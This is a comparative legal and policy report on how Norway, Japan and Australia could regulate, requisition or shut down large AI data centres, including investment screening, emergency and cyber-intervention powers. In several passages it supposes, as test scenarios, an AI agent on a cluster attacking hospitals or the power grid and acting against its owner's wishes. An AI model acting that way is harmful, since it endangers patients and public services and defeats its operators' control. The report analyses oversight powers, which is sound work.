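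Besides imposing penalties, the government could seek to enforce an order under section 2-5 without first winning a lawsuit. The order is itself a basis for enforcement under chapter 13 of Norway's Enforcement Act, which covers duties other than paying money. If someone else can carry out the required action, a court can generally allow that at the company's expense. For simple tasks, this comes close to a step-in power. A technician could disconnect the cables and shut down the generators, but could not provide a password that only Microsoft knows.

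Wiersholm's *Navigating the new EU FDI Screening Regulation in Norwegian M&A*, another law firm's guide, describes the Norwegian system as hard for investors to assess and price, because it works company by company and leaves the authorities wide discretion to intervene. A company choosing between Narvik and Texas may dislike a law that lets the cabinet stop its work on a fairly low standard of risk. Section 2-5 also lets the cabinet issue regulations on which decisions it may take, so it could reduce the uncertainty by setting out in advance when the government would order an AI cluster to shut down and whom it would contact.

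### Registration and the missing screening law

Norway began regulating data centres as such in January 2025, when a new Electronic Communications Act took effect. Operators must register with the communications regulator, Nkom, and give details of their ownership and services. Existing operators had until July 2025 to register. The detailed rules apply from about half a megawatt of power, and the Narvik data centre is hundreds of times over that threshold.

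Operators must also keep their sites reasonably secure and prepare for emergencies. Nkom can inspect them, order them to correct failings and impose penalties. These duties mainly protect customers against burglary, fire, power cuts and similar problems. For telecoms networks, Norwegian law goes further and lets the authorities order extra measures for national preparedness, with the state covering the added cost. The data centre rules would support an order for better locks or more generator fuel. They would be an awkward basis for stopping a model that ran on secure machines, so a government that wanted to do that would use the Security Act.

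Officials learn from registration that a site exists, but registration does not let them decide whether a foreign company may build it. Norway has no general investment screening law. A government-appointed committee reported in 2023 that the existing controls were too narrow and fragmented, according to the government's website, Regjeringen. The committee wanted a single agency to handle all cases, with notification mandatory for investments in sensitive sectors and voluntary for others. Its list of sensitive sectors included artificial intelligence and the supply of internet services, either of which might cover a company like Nscale.

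The trade minister, Cecilie Myrseth, said in March 2026 that the government would publish a proposal for consultation in the first half of the year. According to Teige, the autumn budget postponed this to the autumn, and the government had still not published a proposal by mid-October. Even with a quick consultation, the bill and the parliamentary votes would not come until 2027 or later. The European Union adopted stricter rules for its members' screening systems in June. These rules do not bind Norway, but Wiersholm expects it to move in the same direction.

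BAHR's *Update on coming changes to Norwegian FDI rules and regimes* points out that the new law would apply to whole sectors, so the government would no longer have to identify each important company in advance. That would help with sales of data centres, but it would help with new sites, such as the one Nscale is building at Narvik, only if the final law also covered new-build investment.

Members of the Storting, Norway's parliament, have proposed a more direct method. Stortinget's *Høring om* (2026) lists three motions scheduled for a committee hearing on 24 November 2026. They call for a halt to data centre building, a licensing system for new data centres, and a temporary stop to growth in their electricity use. The concern seems to be electricity more than AI, but licensing would let the government set terms before construction, which it cannot do now. Those terms could include security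 staff, access for inspectors or capacity for Norwegian users. Work at Narvik began in 2025, so new licensing rules might apply only to its later expansion, or to the gigawatt project in Helgeland.

### War, requisition and supply crises

Section 2-5 lets the cabinet prevent threatening activity, which makes it a poor tool for claiming a third of Narvik's capacity. The cabinet could use it to keep a service that Norwegians already had. For instance, if the US government told Microsoft to cut off Norwegian hospitals, the cabinet could treat the disconnection as the threatening activity and forbid it. This would not work if the hospitals had never used the cluster, because there would be no service to protect.

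When Norway is at war, when war threatens, or when the country's independence or security is in danger, the Military Requisitions Act of 1951 lets the armed forces take ownership or use of property they need. In peacetime, the forces send notices to thousands of owners of vehicles, boats, machinery and buildings, telling them what the military would take in a war. They could in principle send such a notice about a data centre. If one of the Act's conditions were met, they could requisition a third of the chips at Narvik for intelligence analysis and leave the rest to Microsoft. The need must be military, so the government could not use the Act to take chips for university researchers.

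For civilian needs, the government would look first at the Business Preparedness Act of 2011. The Act covers crises in the supply of goods and services caused by surges in demand, production failures or transport breakdowns, and it does not require a war. The trade ministry can order companies to give priority to certain customers, restrict their sales, or hand over what the country needs. Lawmakers had food, fuel and medicines in mind. Computing power is also a service, so the ministry could argue that vaccine researchers facing a shortage in a pandemic should get priority at Narvik, though nobody appears to have tested that argument. A lasting wish for more Norwegian computing capacity would not count as a supply crisis.

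The widest powers are in the Emergency Preparedness Act of 1950, which the Storting, Norway's parliament, passed with the German invasion of 1940 in recent memory. If war prevents the Storting from meeting, the cabinet takes over its powers. Even while the Storting functions, the cabinet can make rules with the force of law if war or a threat to the country's independence or security makes it dangerous to wait. Those rules may depart from existing statutes, and ministers must report them to the Storting promptly. The cabinet could use them where requisition falls short. For example, it could order Nordscale's engineers to keep working or Microsoft's Norwegian subsidiary to hand over access codes, though the subsidiary could comply only if it had them.

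The conditions for using the 1950 Act are so strict that the government did not rely on it during the Covid pandemic. Instead, in March 2020 the Storting passed a special law giving the cabinet temporary powers. It passed the law within a week and let it expire after two months. Ministers facing an AI incident short of war could ask for a similar law if they had a week to wait for it.

Compensation depends on whether the state takes property or only restricts its use. Article 105 of the Norwegian Constitution entitles anyone who has to surrender property for public use, including a foreign company, to full compensation. A third of the completed campus will be about 77 megawatts, which would cost some $650 million a year to provide at Epoch AI's rate. A court could also use Microsoft's contracts as evidence of the market price. As under the European Convention on Human Rights, owners have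 much weaker claims when the state only restricts how they use their property. The state might owe nothing if the cabinet switched off the whole site for a weekend to stop a theft.

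## Japan's foreign investment law and narrow wartime powers

A foreign company that wants to set up a cloud business in Japan must currently notify the government and wait for clearance. Once the business exists, Japanese ministers have fewer options than British or Norwegian ones. They have no general power to stop a threatening activity, and the constitution does not let the cabinet make emergency laws. A 2025 cyber defence law lets police officers act directly on a private company's computers. The armed forces can use private property in a war, but lawmakers wrote those powers with hospitals, fuel and building materials in mind.

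### Clearance before an investment

The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 at first prohibited most foreign transactions. It now permits most of them, but foreigners must notify ministers before investing in a "designated sector", an industry that the government links to national security or other essential interests. About 47% of listed Japanese companies work in such a sector, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research analysis *外為法の投資審査制度の見直しの動向* (金本, 2026). An investor must give notice before its stake in a listed company reaches 1%, and before it buys any shares in an unlisted company.

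The investor must then wait 30 days. Ministers can shorten this period or extend it to four months, or to five if an advisory council needs more time. If they think the investment may harm national security, they consult the council and then recommend that the investor change or abandon it. The investor has ten days to answer. If it refuses or stays silent, ministers can order it to comply. An investor that ignores an order or fails to notify risks a forced sale and a fine of up to three times the value of the investment. The people responsible risk up to three years in prison.

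Passive investors can avoid prior notification, mainly by promising not to take board seats, seek the sale of sensitive businesses or look at secret technology. Foreign governments and most state-owned companies cannot use this exemption. Since May 2025, the rules have also had a category of "specified foreign investors" (松本, 鈴木 and colleagues, 2025, *対内直接投資等に係る政省令改正と外国金融機関に係る事前届出・事後報告義務の強化*), which includes companies that must help a foreign government gather intelligence. The Japanese government probably had Chinese law in mind, but American surveillance law can also compel cloud companies to assist, so it may be unclear whether the category covers some of them.

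### Data centres and new subsidiaries

Founding a Japanese subsidiary counts as acquiring shares in an unlisted company, so a foreign company needs clearance if the subsidiary will work in a designated sector. Opening a branch can also require notice. Like Canada, Japan can therefore review an investment in a new data centre before construction. The parent could hardly claim to be a passive investor, since it would choose the directors and run the machines.

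The list of designated sectors follows Japan's standard industrial classification and has no separate entry for data centres. A cloud company that processes customers' data fits "information processing services", which the government designated in 2019 along with software and more of the telecoms industry. A firm that rents out only a building, power and cooling could argue that it is a landlord, and property leasing does not appear to be a designated sector.

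Stricter exemption rules apply to the "core" sectors. The Ministry of Finance's *Public Notice Specifying Core Business Sectors pertaining to Inward Direct Investment, etc* (2020), as amended in 2022, lists data processing as core only if it exclusively serves certain purposes. These include cyber security, essential infrastructure such as power grids, and sensitive personal data on at least a million people. A cluster that trains a private company's models fits none of these. Its owner might still be in a core sector, for example as a registered telecoms carrier or an electricity producer with a power plant of 50 megawatts or more.

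Japan has the same gap as Canada for companies that are already established. Google opened a data centre at Inzai, near Tokyo, in 2023. If its Japanese company constructs another building there and fills it with chips, nobody acquires shares, so there is probably nothing to review. A company may have to notify the government when it changes its business purpose, but adding AI chips does not change the business purpose of a cloud company.

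The government may also soon narrow the requirement for new subsidiaries. Prior notifications rose from 594 in the year to March 2019 to 1,946 in the next, and reached 3,401 in the year to March 2026, according to *対内直接投資審査制度の高度化について* (春木, 柏木 and colleagues, 2026), an article by finance ministry officials. Information and communications technology accounted for 56% of the sectors named in notifications in the year to March 2025. The government plans to require notification only for the parts of that group that it needs to screen, for example for cyber security.

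If ordinary computing services are removed from the list, an American company could set up the test-case cluster and report it only afterwards. The finance ministry officials also describe a plan to require notice from investors in companies that hold certain export-controlled technologies, whatever their sector. This requirement might cover an AI developer with sensitive research in Japan, but probably not a company that only rents out American chips.

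### The 2026 amendment

The Diet, Japan's parliament, amended the Act on 29 May 2026, and the government promulgated the amendment on 5 June. Most of it must take effect within a year of promulgation, and 金本 expects it to start around spring 2027. The government will set many of the details in cabinet orders, according to Debevoise's *Japan Expands Investment Screening Regime, Forms CFIUS-Like Investment Screening Panel* (2026).

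Until then, Japan cannot normally review a deal in which one foreign company buys another that owns a Japanese business. Under the amendment, an investor will have to notify the government before acquiring half or more of the votes in the foreign owner, or before its associates take a majority of the seats on the owner's board. This will apply to ordinary investors only if the foreign owner holds at least half of the Japanese company, but to riskier investors, such as foreign governments, if it holds at least 1%. An ordinary investor that bought 40% of an American data centre operator would normally fall outside the Japanese rule, although British ministers could review the same purchase if the operator did business in the United Kingdom.

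Japanese officials cannot easily enforce an order against a buyer with no property in Japan. So if an order to the new parent would be very unlikely to work, the amendment lets ministers order the company that directly owns the Japanese shares to sell them.

The amendment also gives a firmer legal basis to the promises that officials already ask investors to make. An investor might promise not to see secret information, or not to propose closing a business on which Japan depends. To drop the promise later, it will have to notify ministers, who can refuse or demand a different one. If it breaks the promise, they can force it to sell its shares. This would suit an AI cluster, because ministers could ask an American operator to promise to keep serving Japanese hospitals in return for clearance, and the operator could not stop years later without notifying them. But they must link the promise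 to a risk to national security or another interest that the Act protects, as British ministers must.

Ministers will gain some power over investments outside the designated sectors. For five years after such an investment, they will be able to demand information, and then order safeguards or a sale, if world events or other changes have made it dangerous. In an emergency they can give the order without the usual recommendation. This power covers only high-risk investors that acquired 10% or more, and few American technology companies are likely to qualify. If the government removes ordinary computing from the designated sectors, it may therefore have no power under this Act to review an American-owned cluster before or after construction.

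One part of the reform, the Japan Foreign Investment Committee, is already working. The government set it up on 29 June 2026, with the finance ministry and the National Security Secretariat as co-chairs and the foreign, economy and defence ministries as the other main members. Commentators compare it to CFIUS, the American committee that screens foreign investment, but Kang and Belosludova (2026) point out in *Japan Passes FEFTA Amendments Expanding FDI Screening* that Japan has not created a separate central body of the American kind. The finance minister and the minister responsible for the industry still decide, but they must now consult other departments when national security requires it.

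### Two investors that ministers turned away

Japanese ministers have issued only one order to stop an investment. In 2008 The Children's Investment Fund, a London-based hedge fund, held 9.9% of the electricity company J-Power and wanted to raise its stake to as much as 20%. J-Power owned important transmission lines and was building a nuclear power station. The government feared that a shareholder seeking higher returns might weaken the electricity supply or the country's nuclear policy. In April it recommended that the fund drop the plan, and in May, after the fund refused, it prohibited the purchase. The fund sold its existing stake later that year.

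The next formal recommendation came eighteen years later, on 22 April 2026, when ministers advised MBK Partners, a private equity firm based in South Korea, to drop its bid for Makino Milling Machine. Makino makes machine tools that can have military uses, and officials worried that MBK might gain access to sensitive information. Mondaq's *Japan Blocks Foreign Acquisition on National Security Grounds Signaling Increased Scrutiny* counts this as the second blocked transaction, although the finance ministry officials list a recommendation and no order. Soon afterwards, the press reported that the government had cleared MBK's purchase of an aluminium company, so the target seems to have mattered more than the buyer.

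The small number of formal interventions understates the government's influence. Investors withdrew 363 notifications in the year to March 2025, about one for every eight filed. 金本 explains that an investor who senses a refusal has good reason to withdraw before ministers make a recommendation. Investors must have withdrawn some of the 363 for commercial reasons, and the government does not publish a list of the others. An American company that sensed a refusal would probably also negotiate or withdraw quietly. It could not count on its nationality to protect it, since both investors that ministers are known to have turned away came from friendly countries.

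### Equipment checks for essential services

The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 lets ministers check the equipment behind Japan's essential services. Companies that ministers designate in sectors such as electricity, telecoms, banking and railways must file a plan naming the suppliers before they install important equipment or hire someone to maintain it. Officials then have 30 days, which they can extend by up to three months, to look for ways a foreign government or another outsider could use the equipment to disrupt the service. Ministers can then recommend changes and, if necessary, order them.

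Japan had designated 257 operators in 15 sectors by July 2025. They filed 972 plans in the regime's first ten and a half months, according to *経済安全保障の更なる推進に向けた提言* (2026), a report by the government's expert panel on economic security law (経済安全保障法制に関する有識者会議).

Data centres are not one of the sectors, and the Diet's June 2026 amendment to this Act added only medical services. In January, the expert panel had recommended that the government study more carefully how to protect data in data centres and clouds, and how to find out where the data centres are. It also warned against rules that would hold back construction. Japan is behind Norway on locating data centres, since Norway already makes operators register.

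The Act can still affect a cluster through its customers. If a designated bank moves its payment system to rented machines, officials can review the cloud company as a supplier. New forms planned for this winter will require the bank to give either the location of any data centre housing the equipment and its operator's name, or the region of the cloud service it uses, according to the 経済安全保障法制に関する有識者会議's *第３回基幹インフラに関する検討会合 議事のポイント・検討会合資料* (2026), papers from a July panel meeting. Ministers could then order the bank to choose another supplier, but they could not use the Act to tell the cloud company which other customers to accept or which models to run.

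Members of the Diet discussed advanced AI while debating the amendment. Committees in both houses passed resolutions naming Anthropic's model Claude Mythos as an example of AI that makes cyber attacks more sophisticated, and asked the government to consider whether the infrastructure rules were sufficient. The committees wanted to protect power companies and banks from attacks. They did not ask in either resolution for a power over the clusters where such models run.

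### What the police can do on private systems

The cyber defence legislation of May 2025 gives officials a more direct power. One of its two acts amends the laws governing the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's armed forces, to let both enter computers used in an attack and make them harmless. The other requires designated infrastructure operators to report attacks and improves the flow of warnings from the government to companies.

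Specially appointed police officers can use this power when a computer is taking part in an attack or holds a malicious program, and serious harm to life, health or property is likely without urgent action. They can order the computer's administrator to take protective measures over the network, or take the measures themselves, for example by deleting the program. An independent commission must normally approve this in advance, but officers can inform it afterwards if there is no time. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to take part if the attack is foreign and highly organised. The law required these powers to start within 18 months of its promulgation, so they should have taken effect by November 2026.

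This is a step-in power, which the British bill lacks and Australian officials have under a different kind of law. It would suit a case in which an AI agent on a Japanese cluster was attacking hospitals. The officers could order the operator to block the agent's connections within hours, without a declaration of emergency. A court might have to decide whether the law covers an attack that no human intended, but the danger to patients would be obvious.

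The theft of a model could also qualify, because the law protects property as well as life. The police can work only through the network, and a well-protected cluster would keep them out almost as effectively as it keeps out other intruders. In practice they would depend on the operator, and an order to the administrator would probably be more useful than trying to break in. The police could not use this power at all against a company that was training a dangerous model on machines that weren't being used to attack anyone.

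Japan's main AI law, which the Diet also passed in May 2025, does not fill that gap. It lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but it sets no penalties and gives no power to shut a system down.

### Article 103 and the armed forces

The wartime powers over private property in Article 103 of the Self-Defense Forces Act apply only after the prime minister has ordered the forces, normally with the Diet's consent, to defend Japan against an armed attack or a clear and imminent danger of one. Since 2015 the forces have also been able to fight when an attack on a friendly country threatens Japan's survival, but the Article 103 powers do not apply then.

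Prefectural governors usually exercise the wartime powers, at the request of the defence minister or a commander. They can take control of hospitals, clinics and other facilities that a cabinet order lists, such as shipyards, ports and vehicle repair shops. Data centres are not on the list, but the cabinet could probably add them without a new law.

Article 103 of the Self-Defense Forces Act allows the use of land, buildings and goods in general. A data centre is a building and its chips are movable goods, so the text seems broad enough for the forces to use a third of a cluster for intelligence analysis. The forces would have to need the data centre for their operations, and it would have to be in the area where they are operating or in another area designated by the prime minister.

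In a designated area away from the fighting, governors can order people to work, but only those in medicine, construction and transport. The statute itself names these fields, so the cabinet cannot add computer engineers by changing its own order. A governor could therefore order builders to repair a data centre, but could not order its network engineers to work. The law sets no penalty for anyone who refuses such an order. A company commits an offence if it hides or removes goods it has been ordered to store, but only businesses that produce, trade, store or transport such goods can receive that order. It would apply more naturally to a dealer with servers in a warehouse than to a cloud company using them.

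### Property rights without an emergency clause

Article 29 of the Japanese constitution protects property and allows the state to take it for public use only with just compensation. Article 103 of the Self-Defense Forces Act requires the government to pay for losses that normally result from using or taking property. Where a statute does not mention compensation, the Supreme Court has said that an owner may be able to claim it directly under the constitution. As in Norway, the state might owe nothing for a short shutdown to stop an attack.

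Japan's constitution has no general emergency clause and provides only for an emergency session of the upper house when the lower house is dissolved. Its drafters remembered how earlier governments had used emergency decrees and the National Mobilisation Act of 1938, which let officials take over factories and conscript workers. The Liberal Democratic Party has long wanted to add an emergency clause. For now, the cabinet cannot do what British ministers can under the Civil Contingencies Act, and any new power over AI clusters has to come from the Diet.

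The existing peacetime laws cover particular dangers. Under the disaster law, mayors can use private land, buildings and objects for urgent rescue work. The pandemic law lets governors take medicines, food and similar goods, and use land and buildings for temporary clinics. Neither law clearly covers computing power for vaccine research, even though the country might need it.

Japan's power to restrict electricity use comes closer to a power to shut down a data centre. In the summer of 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, the government ordered large electricity users in eastern Japan to cut their peak demand by 15%, with looser limits for data centres. The law permits such orders only to deal with an electricity shortage, so ministers would need a pretext to use it against a dangerous model. The site's generators could also keep the machines running.

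Even so, the Diet can act quickly. In March 2020 it took three days to pass a cabinet amendment that applied the pandemic law to Covid. That would be fast enough for a dispute over a training run that lasts months, but too slow to stop a theft that takes a day.

### The powers applied to Sakai

At Sakai, near Osaka, the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank agreed in 2025 to buy much of a former Sharp television-panel factory for about ¥100 billion and turn it into an AI data centre. It planned to supply the site with about 150 megawatts of electricity and open it in 2026. The Nikkei newspaper reported that SoftBank would use the site for AI agents developed with OpenAI. The two companies also have a joint venture that sells OpenAI's technology to Japanese companies. OpenAI, the American company involved at Sakai, is therefore a customer or partner of the building's Japanese owner.

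SoftBank did not need foreign investment clearance to build at Sakai, assuming that foreigners did not control the company. A foreign investor taking over SoftBank would need clearance, because telecoms is a core sector. A foreign company buying the Sakai business would probably need it too. It is less clear whether a buyer would need clearance if it took only the land and building and leased them back, since it would acquire neither a company nor a computing business. An expert panel has proposed requiring permits for buyers of land near important sites, according to Japan Today's *Onoda to speed up land purchase law changes after panel proposals*, but these would cover Sakai only if it were near such a site.

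Japanese ministers would have little say over a change of American partner. From 2027, an investor that bought half of OpenAI might have to notify Japan because OpenAI has a Japanese subsidiary, if that subsidiary's sector was still on the list. But Japan could not review a transfer of OpenAI's computing contract to another firm, because no shares would change hands. British and Norwegian ownership rules have similar difficulty covering tenants.

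If intruders were copying a model at Sakai, the police could order SoftBank to cut the affected connections under the cyber defence law. SoftBank has staff on site and depends on the government for its telecoms business, so it would almost certainly obey, and would probably have acted already. Ministers would find it much harder to stop a model they considered dangerous if it had not attacked anyone. They would have to rely on "administrative guidance", a formal request that a company has no legal duty to follow.

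Japanese companies often follow such requests. In 2024, after a data leak through the South Korean company Naver, the communications ministry twice issued guidance asking LY Corporation, which runs the messaging app Line, to reduce its technical dependence on Naver and review the capital relationship with Naver, a shareholder. LY promised to end its outsourcing to Naver, but SoftBank and Naver kept their shared ownership, and the request led to a diplomatic dispute with South Korea. Guidance to stop an American model might similarly lead to both practical cooperation and diplomatic trouble.

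The Japanese government could reserve a third of Sakai only by contract or, under Article 103, after an armed attack on Japan. Sakai's 150 megawatts of supply leaves perhaps 100 to 125 for the computers after cooling and other overheads. At Epoch AI's rate, providing a third of that would cost about $280 million to $350 million a year. The government could get some of the capacity more cheaply through the Economic Security Promotion Act, which lets it subsidise the supply of certain products, including cloud software. In 2024 the economy ministry offered SoftBank up to ¥42.1 billion for AI computing under the Act. Officials could ask for machines for Japanese scientists as a condition of the next subsidy. If private supply fails, the state can also acquire facilities and hire a company to run them, but the scheme does not appear to let it take them from an unwilling owner.

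## Australia's power to intervene in a data centre

Australian officials can enter a data centre, change what its computers do and remove machines if a serious cyber attack is under way and the companies involved cannot or will not deal with it. Japanese police, by contrast, can act only over the network. The Australian power comes from the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2018), which lists data storage and processing among its sectors. But most of the Act applies only to certain data centres, and a cluster that serves one American AI company may not be covered.

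Before 2018 the government handled the security of critical infrastructure mainly through foreign investment law, according to ANAO, the national audit office. The first version of the Act covered four classes of asset. In December 2021 Parliament raised the number to 22, added data centres and created the powers to intervene.

### Customers decide which data centres count

A data centre counts as critical if a commercial provider owns or operates it and uses it "wholly or primarily" to store or process business critical data for Australian governments, their agencies, or companies responsible for other critical infrastructure, such as major banks and power networks. The provider must also know that the data centre is used this way. Business critical data includes personal information on at least 20,000 people and the information needed to run critical infrastructure.

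The Act's definition of a critical asset has no size threshold, whereas the British cyber security bill sets one in megawatts. A small data hall holding state health records could qualify, while the 500-megawatt cluster in the test case would not. If the Australian government later rented a third of that cluster, the site as a whole would still not be used primarily for the government. But the Act defines an asset broadly enough to include a single computer system, so officials could perhaps treat the government's third as a separate critical asset.

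The minister for home affairs can bring other sites under the law if the minister believes they are critical to Australia's stability, defence or national security. The minister can name them in published rules after consulting the states for 28 days, or less if the matter is urgent. The minister can instead declare a site privately, but only if publicity would create a risk. The company normally gets 28 days to comment, and anyone who reveals the declaration commits an offence. Outsiders cannot tell whether a minister has privately declared an AI data centre, because the government publishes only the number of declarations each year.

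The company responsible for a critical data centre generally has to tell the government who owns and runs it, keep a plan for managing risks, and report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. If the minister also declares the site a system of national significance, officials can require tests of its defences and make the company install software that reports on its systems.

### The general power of direction

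Under section 32, the minister can order the owner or operator of a critical asset to take or stop an action if there is a risk of an act or omission "prejudicial to security". In Australian law, security mostly means protection from espionage, sabotage, foreign interference and political violence, and an accident involving an AI system does not fit well into any of these categories.

Before issuing an order, the minister must try to negotiate and must be satisfied that no other regulatory system could deal with the risk. ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, must also have issued an adverse security assessment of the company that would receive the order. This requirement makes sense for a company under the influence of a hostile foreign government, but would be awkward to apply to an American cloud company that was itself the victim of a break-in. The minister must then consult the state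 government and give the company 28 days to respond, or less in an emergency.

The fine for a single breach is under A$500,000, less than the test-case cluster costs to run for an hour. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, which a large company would probably obey. iTnews' *Australia's critical infrastructure security laws "toothless"* reports that the cyber security researcher Jill Slay, in an independent review delivered in January 2026, called the Act "toothless" and found that companies treat penalties as a cost of doing business.

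In March 2026 the government proposed five changes to the Security of Critical Infrastructure (SOCI) Act. The first would amend section 32, according to *Strengthening critical infrastructure resilience*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The package would also allow restrictions on high-risk suppliers, according to Cyber Daily's *Government proposes 5 changes to SOCI Act* (2026). The changes still appear to be proposals.

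### Three stages of government assistance

Part 3A of the Act is faster and goes further. It applies when an incident affecting at least one critical infrastructure asset has happened, is happening or is imminent. Harm to the confidentiality of stored information counts as affecting the asset. There must also be a material risk of serious damage to Australia's stability, defence or national security, and no other regulatory system may offer a practical and effective response.

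The secretary of home affairs, the department's most senior official, must apply to the minister, who must decide personally. The application and the decision can both be oral if paperwork would take too long. The minister can authorise any of three measures.

| | Order for information | Order to act | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The secretary demands information about the incident | The secretary orders a company to do or stop doing a specified thing | The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, works on the systems itself |
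| Extra conditions | The information may help officials decide whether to use other powers | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps | The incident is a cyber security incident, an order to act would not work, and the companies together are unwilling or unable to respond |
| Approval | Home affairs minister | Home affairs minister, for each specific order | Home affairs minister, with the agreement of the prime minister and defence minister |
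| Time limit | 20 days, renewable | 20 days, renewable | 20 days, renewable |
| Forbidden | Intercepting communications | Attacking the culprits' systems; making the company let ASD intervene | Attacking the culprits' systems; intercepting communications; force against people |
| Penalty for refusing | Civil penalty | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both | Civil penalty for refusing access or help |

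Each measure must also be proportionate and technically feasible. Before an order to act or an intervention, the minister must send the company a draft and allow 24 hours for comments, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. The minister could skip this step if, for example, intruders were copying a model.

During an intervention, ASD can copy, change or delete data, alter how a computer works, disconnect it from the network or remove it from the site. Police may break down a door to let ASD's staff in. The staff can demand passwords and technical help, although the people who have the passwords may be abroad. ASD must return the computers once it no longer needs them. *Government Assistance*, a guide from the government's critical infrastructure centre (CISC), calls intervention a measure "of absolute last resort".

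Once an incident affects a critical asset, the minister can also authorise orders and interventions at any other asset in the Act's sectors. Suppose an AI agent running on a cluster in Queensland attacks a hospital with an intensive care unit. The hospital is a critical asset, and the cluster, if it sells computing or AI services, belongs to the data processing sector. The government could then act at the cluster even though the cluster isn't a critical asset, which the British bill may not allow. But a company that used its cluster only to train its own models could argue that it provided no data processing service and was therefore outside the Act's data processing sector.

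### Review, and what changed in 2024

A company has few ways to challenge these decisions. The law firm Lander & Rogers points out that Part 3A is exempt from the main statute on judicial review of government decisions. The constitution still lets the courts decide whether a minister exceeded their legal powers, but a judgment would probably come long after a 20-day order had expired. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security oversees ASD's work, and the secretary must notify Parliament's intelligence committee of every incident in which officials use the powers.

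Until December 2024, all three measures applied only to cyber security incidents. Parliament then extended the first two to incidents of any kind, such as floods, power failures or industrial accidents. It also let the minister use Part 3A for an incident linked to a declared national emergency without separately finding a risk of serious damage. Under another amendment, a data storage system counts as part of a critical asset if the same company runs both, the system holds business critical data, and a threat to the system could also harm the asset.

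The change makes it easier for the minister to respond to AI accidents. Under the Act, access to a computer is unauthorised if the "person" causing it is not entitled to do so, and an AI agent acting against its owner's wishes is not obviously a person. The minister no longer has to settle whether the agent is a person before ordering a company to switch it off, because the minister can now act on any serious incident. The question still matters for an intervention by ASD. The government is considering a clearer definition of a cyber security incident, according to White & Case's *Review of the SOCI Act*.

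No minister appears to have used any of the three measures. Before Parliament created them, its intelligence committee expected them to be used rarely or never, according to iTnews' *Govt cyber incident intervention powers likely to be rushed in*. Global Shield Australia, a policy group, told the independent review that the last-resort powers were untested and needed regular exercises with industry. That seems right for AI clusters in particular, since ASD's staff would have to find one model among tens of thousands of chips in a system they might never have seen.

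### Foreign investment review

Australia's foreign investment law, the Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975, depends partly on the same definition of critical infrastructure. Since 2021 a foreign company has needed the treasurer's approval to start or buy into a "national security business", whatever the price, and this category includes companies responsible for critical infrastructure. A foreign company therefore needs approval to build a data centre for government records, but may not need it on this ground to build a cluster for a private AI company.

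A foreign-owned data centre may come under review because of the land it occupies. Foreigners normally need approval to buy vacant commercial land at any price, or to lease it if the lease is likely to run for more than five years. They also need approval for large takeovers, and the threshold for most private American buyers is roughly A$1.5 billion. The treasurer can call in many other investments for review on national security grounds up to ten years after they are made.

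A decision normally takes 30 days, but the treasurer can extend this by up to 90 days. In most land and takeover cases, the treasurer considers whether the investment is against the national interest, a wider test than national security. Conditions on the investment might require the investor to keep data in Australia, appoint Australian directors or admit auditors. The maximum penalty for breaking them is hundreds of millions of dollars, so an American operator would have far more reason to obey a condition than an order under section 32.

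The treasurer can also reopen an approval given since January 2021 if a national security risk has emerged, provided that the investor misled the government or that its business or the wider circumstances have changed materially. After trying to negotiate, the treasurer can impose new conditions or order a sale, and the investor can ask a tribunal to review the finding of risk. British ministers cannot reopen a deal they have cleared if it was honestly notified to them. The home affairs minister does not have to wait for the treasurer, because under section 32 the minister must ignore the treasurer's power when considering whether another law could deal with the risk.

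The government has sometimes protected itself as a customer instead. In 2016, Chinese investors agreed to buy almost half of Global Switch, a British company whose Sydney data centre held Australian defence files. The Defence Department then decided to move the files, at an expected cost of about A$200 million.

### The September 2026 consultation

The federal government wants American companies to train their most advanced models in Australia, and in September 2026 it asked for views on the terms. *Getting it right* (2026), the consultation paper from the prime minister's department (PM&C), proposes national standards for all large data centres. Developers would have to support the shift to clean energy, save water, avoid raising costs for other consumers, consult local people and help train workers.

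Sites that train AI would face further conditions covering security and safety, investment in local skills and research, and support for Australian writers, artists and journalists. The government could reasonably use the research condition to ask for computing time for Australian universities.

The paper takes a permissive approach to ownership. Its idea of "sovereign AI capability" includes partnerships with leading foreign AI companies, and it stresses that the data centres should be secure and in Australia. The proposed standards are not yet binding and would supplement state planning rules.

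### The Western Downs site

The largest test of these rules may come at Western Downs Digital Park, a proposed A$32 billion campus in rural Queensland. Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre agreement for the site in September, according to iTnews' *Anthropic signs first Australian data centre agreement*. Zerra DC would develop and operate the campus, and Anthropic would be its long-term main tenant.

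MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026) gives the campus a peak capacity of 2.16 gigawatts and four halls of 360 megawatts each. The halls total 1.44 gigawatts, so the rest is presumably for cooling and other overheads. If so, the campus would have almost three times the IT power of the test-case cluster and more than Colossus 2 has now.

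The project may never reach that size. It passed its federal environmental check on 25 November 2026, but within days Queensland postponed its decision until 2027 (Constantin, *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027*, 2026). The state is taking 60 business days to study the effects on energy, water and local infrastructure (Radar Digital, *Queensland suspends license for Anthropic data center*, 2026). Residents and others had sent 595 submissions opposing the project or asking for a delay, and only two submissions clearly supported it (Information Age, *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat*, 2026). President Trump has threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, but Australian ministers say they still want the investment.

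If the campus goes ahead, the federal government would probably have strong powers over its sale. A foreign takeover of Zerra would almost certainly be large enough to need the treasurer's approval. Anthropic's lease is likely to be an interest in land, so another foreign company that took it over would probably need approval too. The British and Japanese rules are much less certain to cover a change of tenant. The treasurer might also be able to review the purchase of a large stake in Anthropic, because of the company's Australian business.

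Whether the government could shut the site down within a day would depend on what had gone wrong. If an AI agent at the site were attacking hospitals or the power grid, the minister could order Zerra and Anthropic to stop it and, if they failed, send in ASD with the agreement of the prime minister and defence minister. Officials could do all of this in hours. If intruders were copying a Claude model and nothing else was affected, the government might have no power under Part 3A, because a cluster that mainly serves Anthropic's own business is not a critical asset. The minister could first try to make an urgent private declaration that the site was critical, but would have to explain why it would be dangerous for the public to know. It would be safer to list the site in the published rules before it opens.

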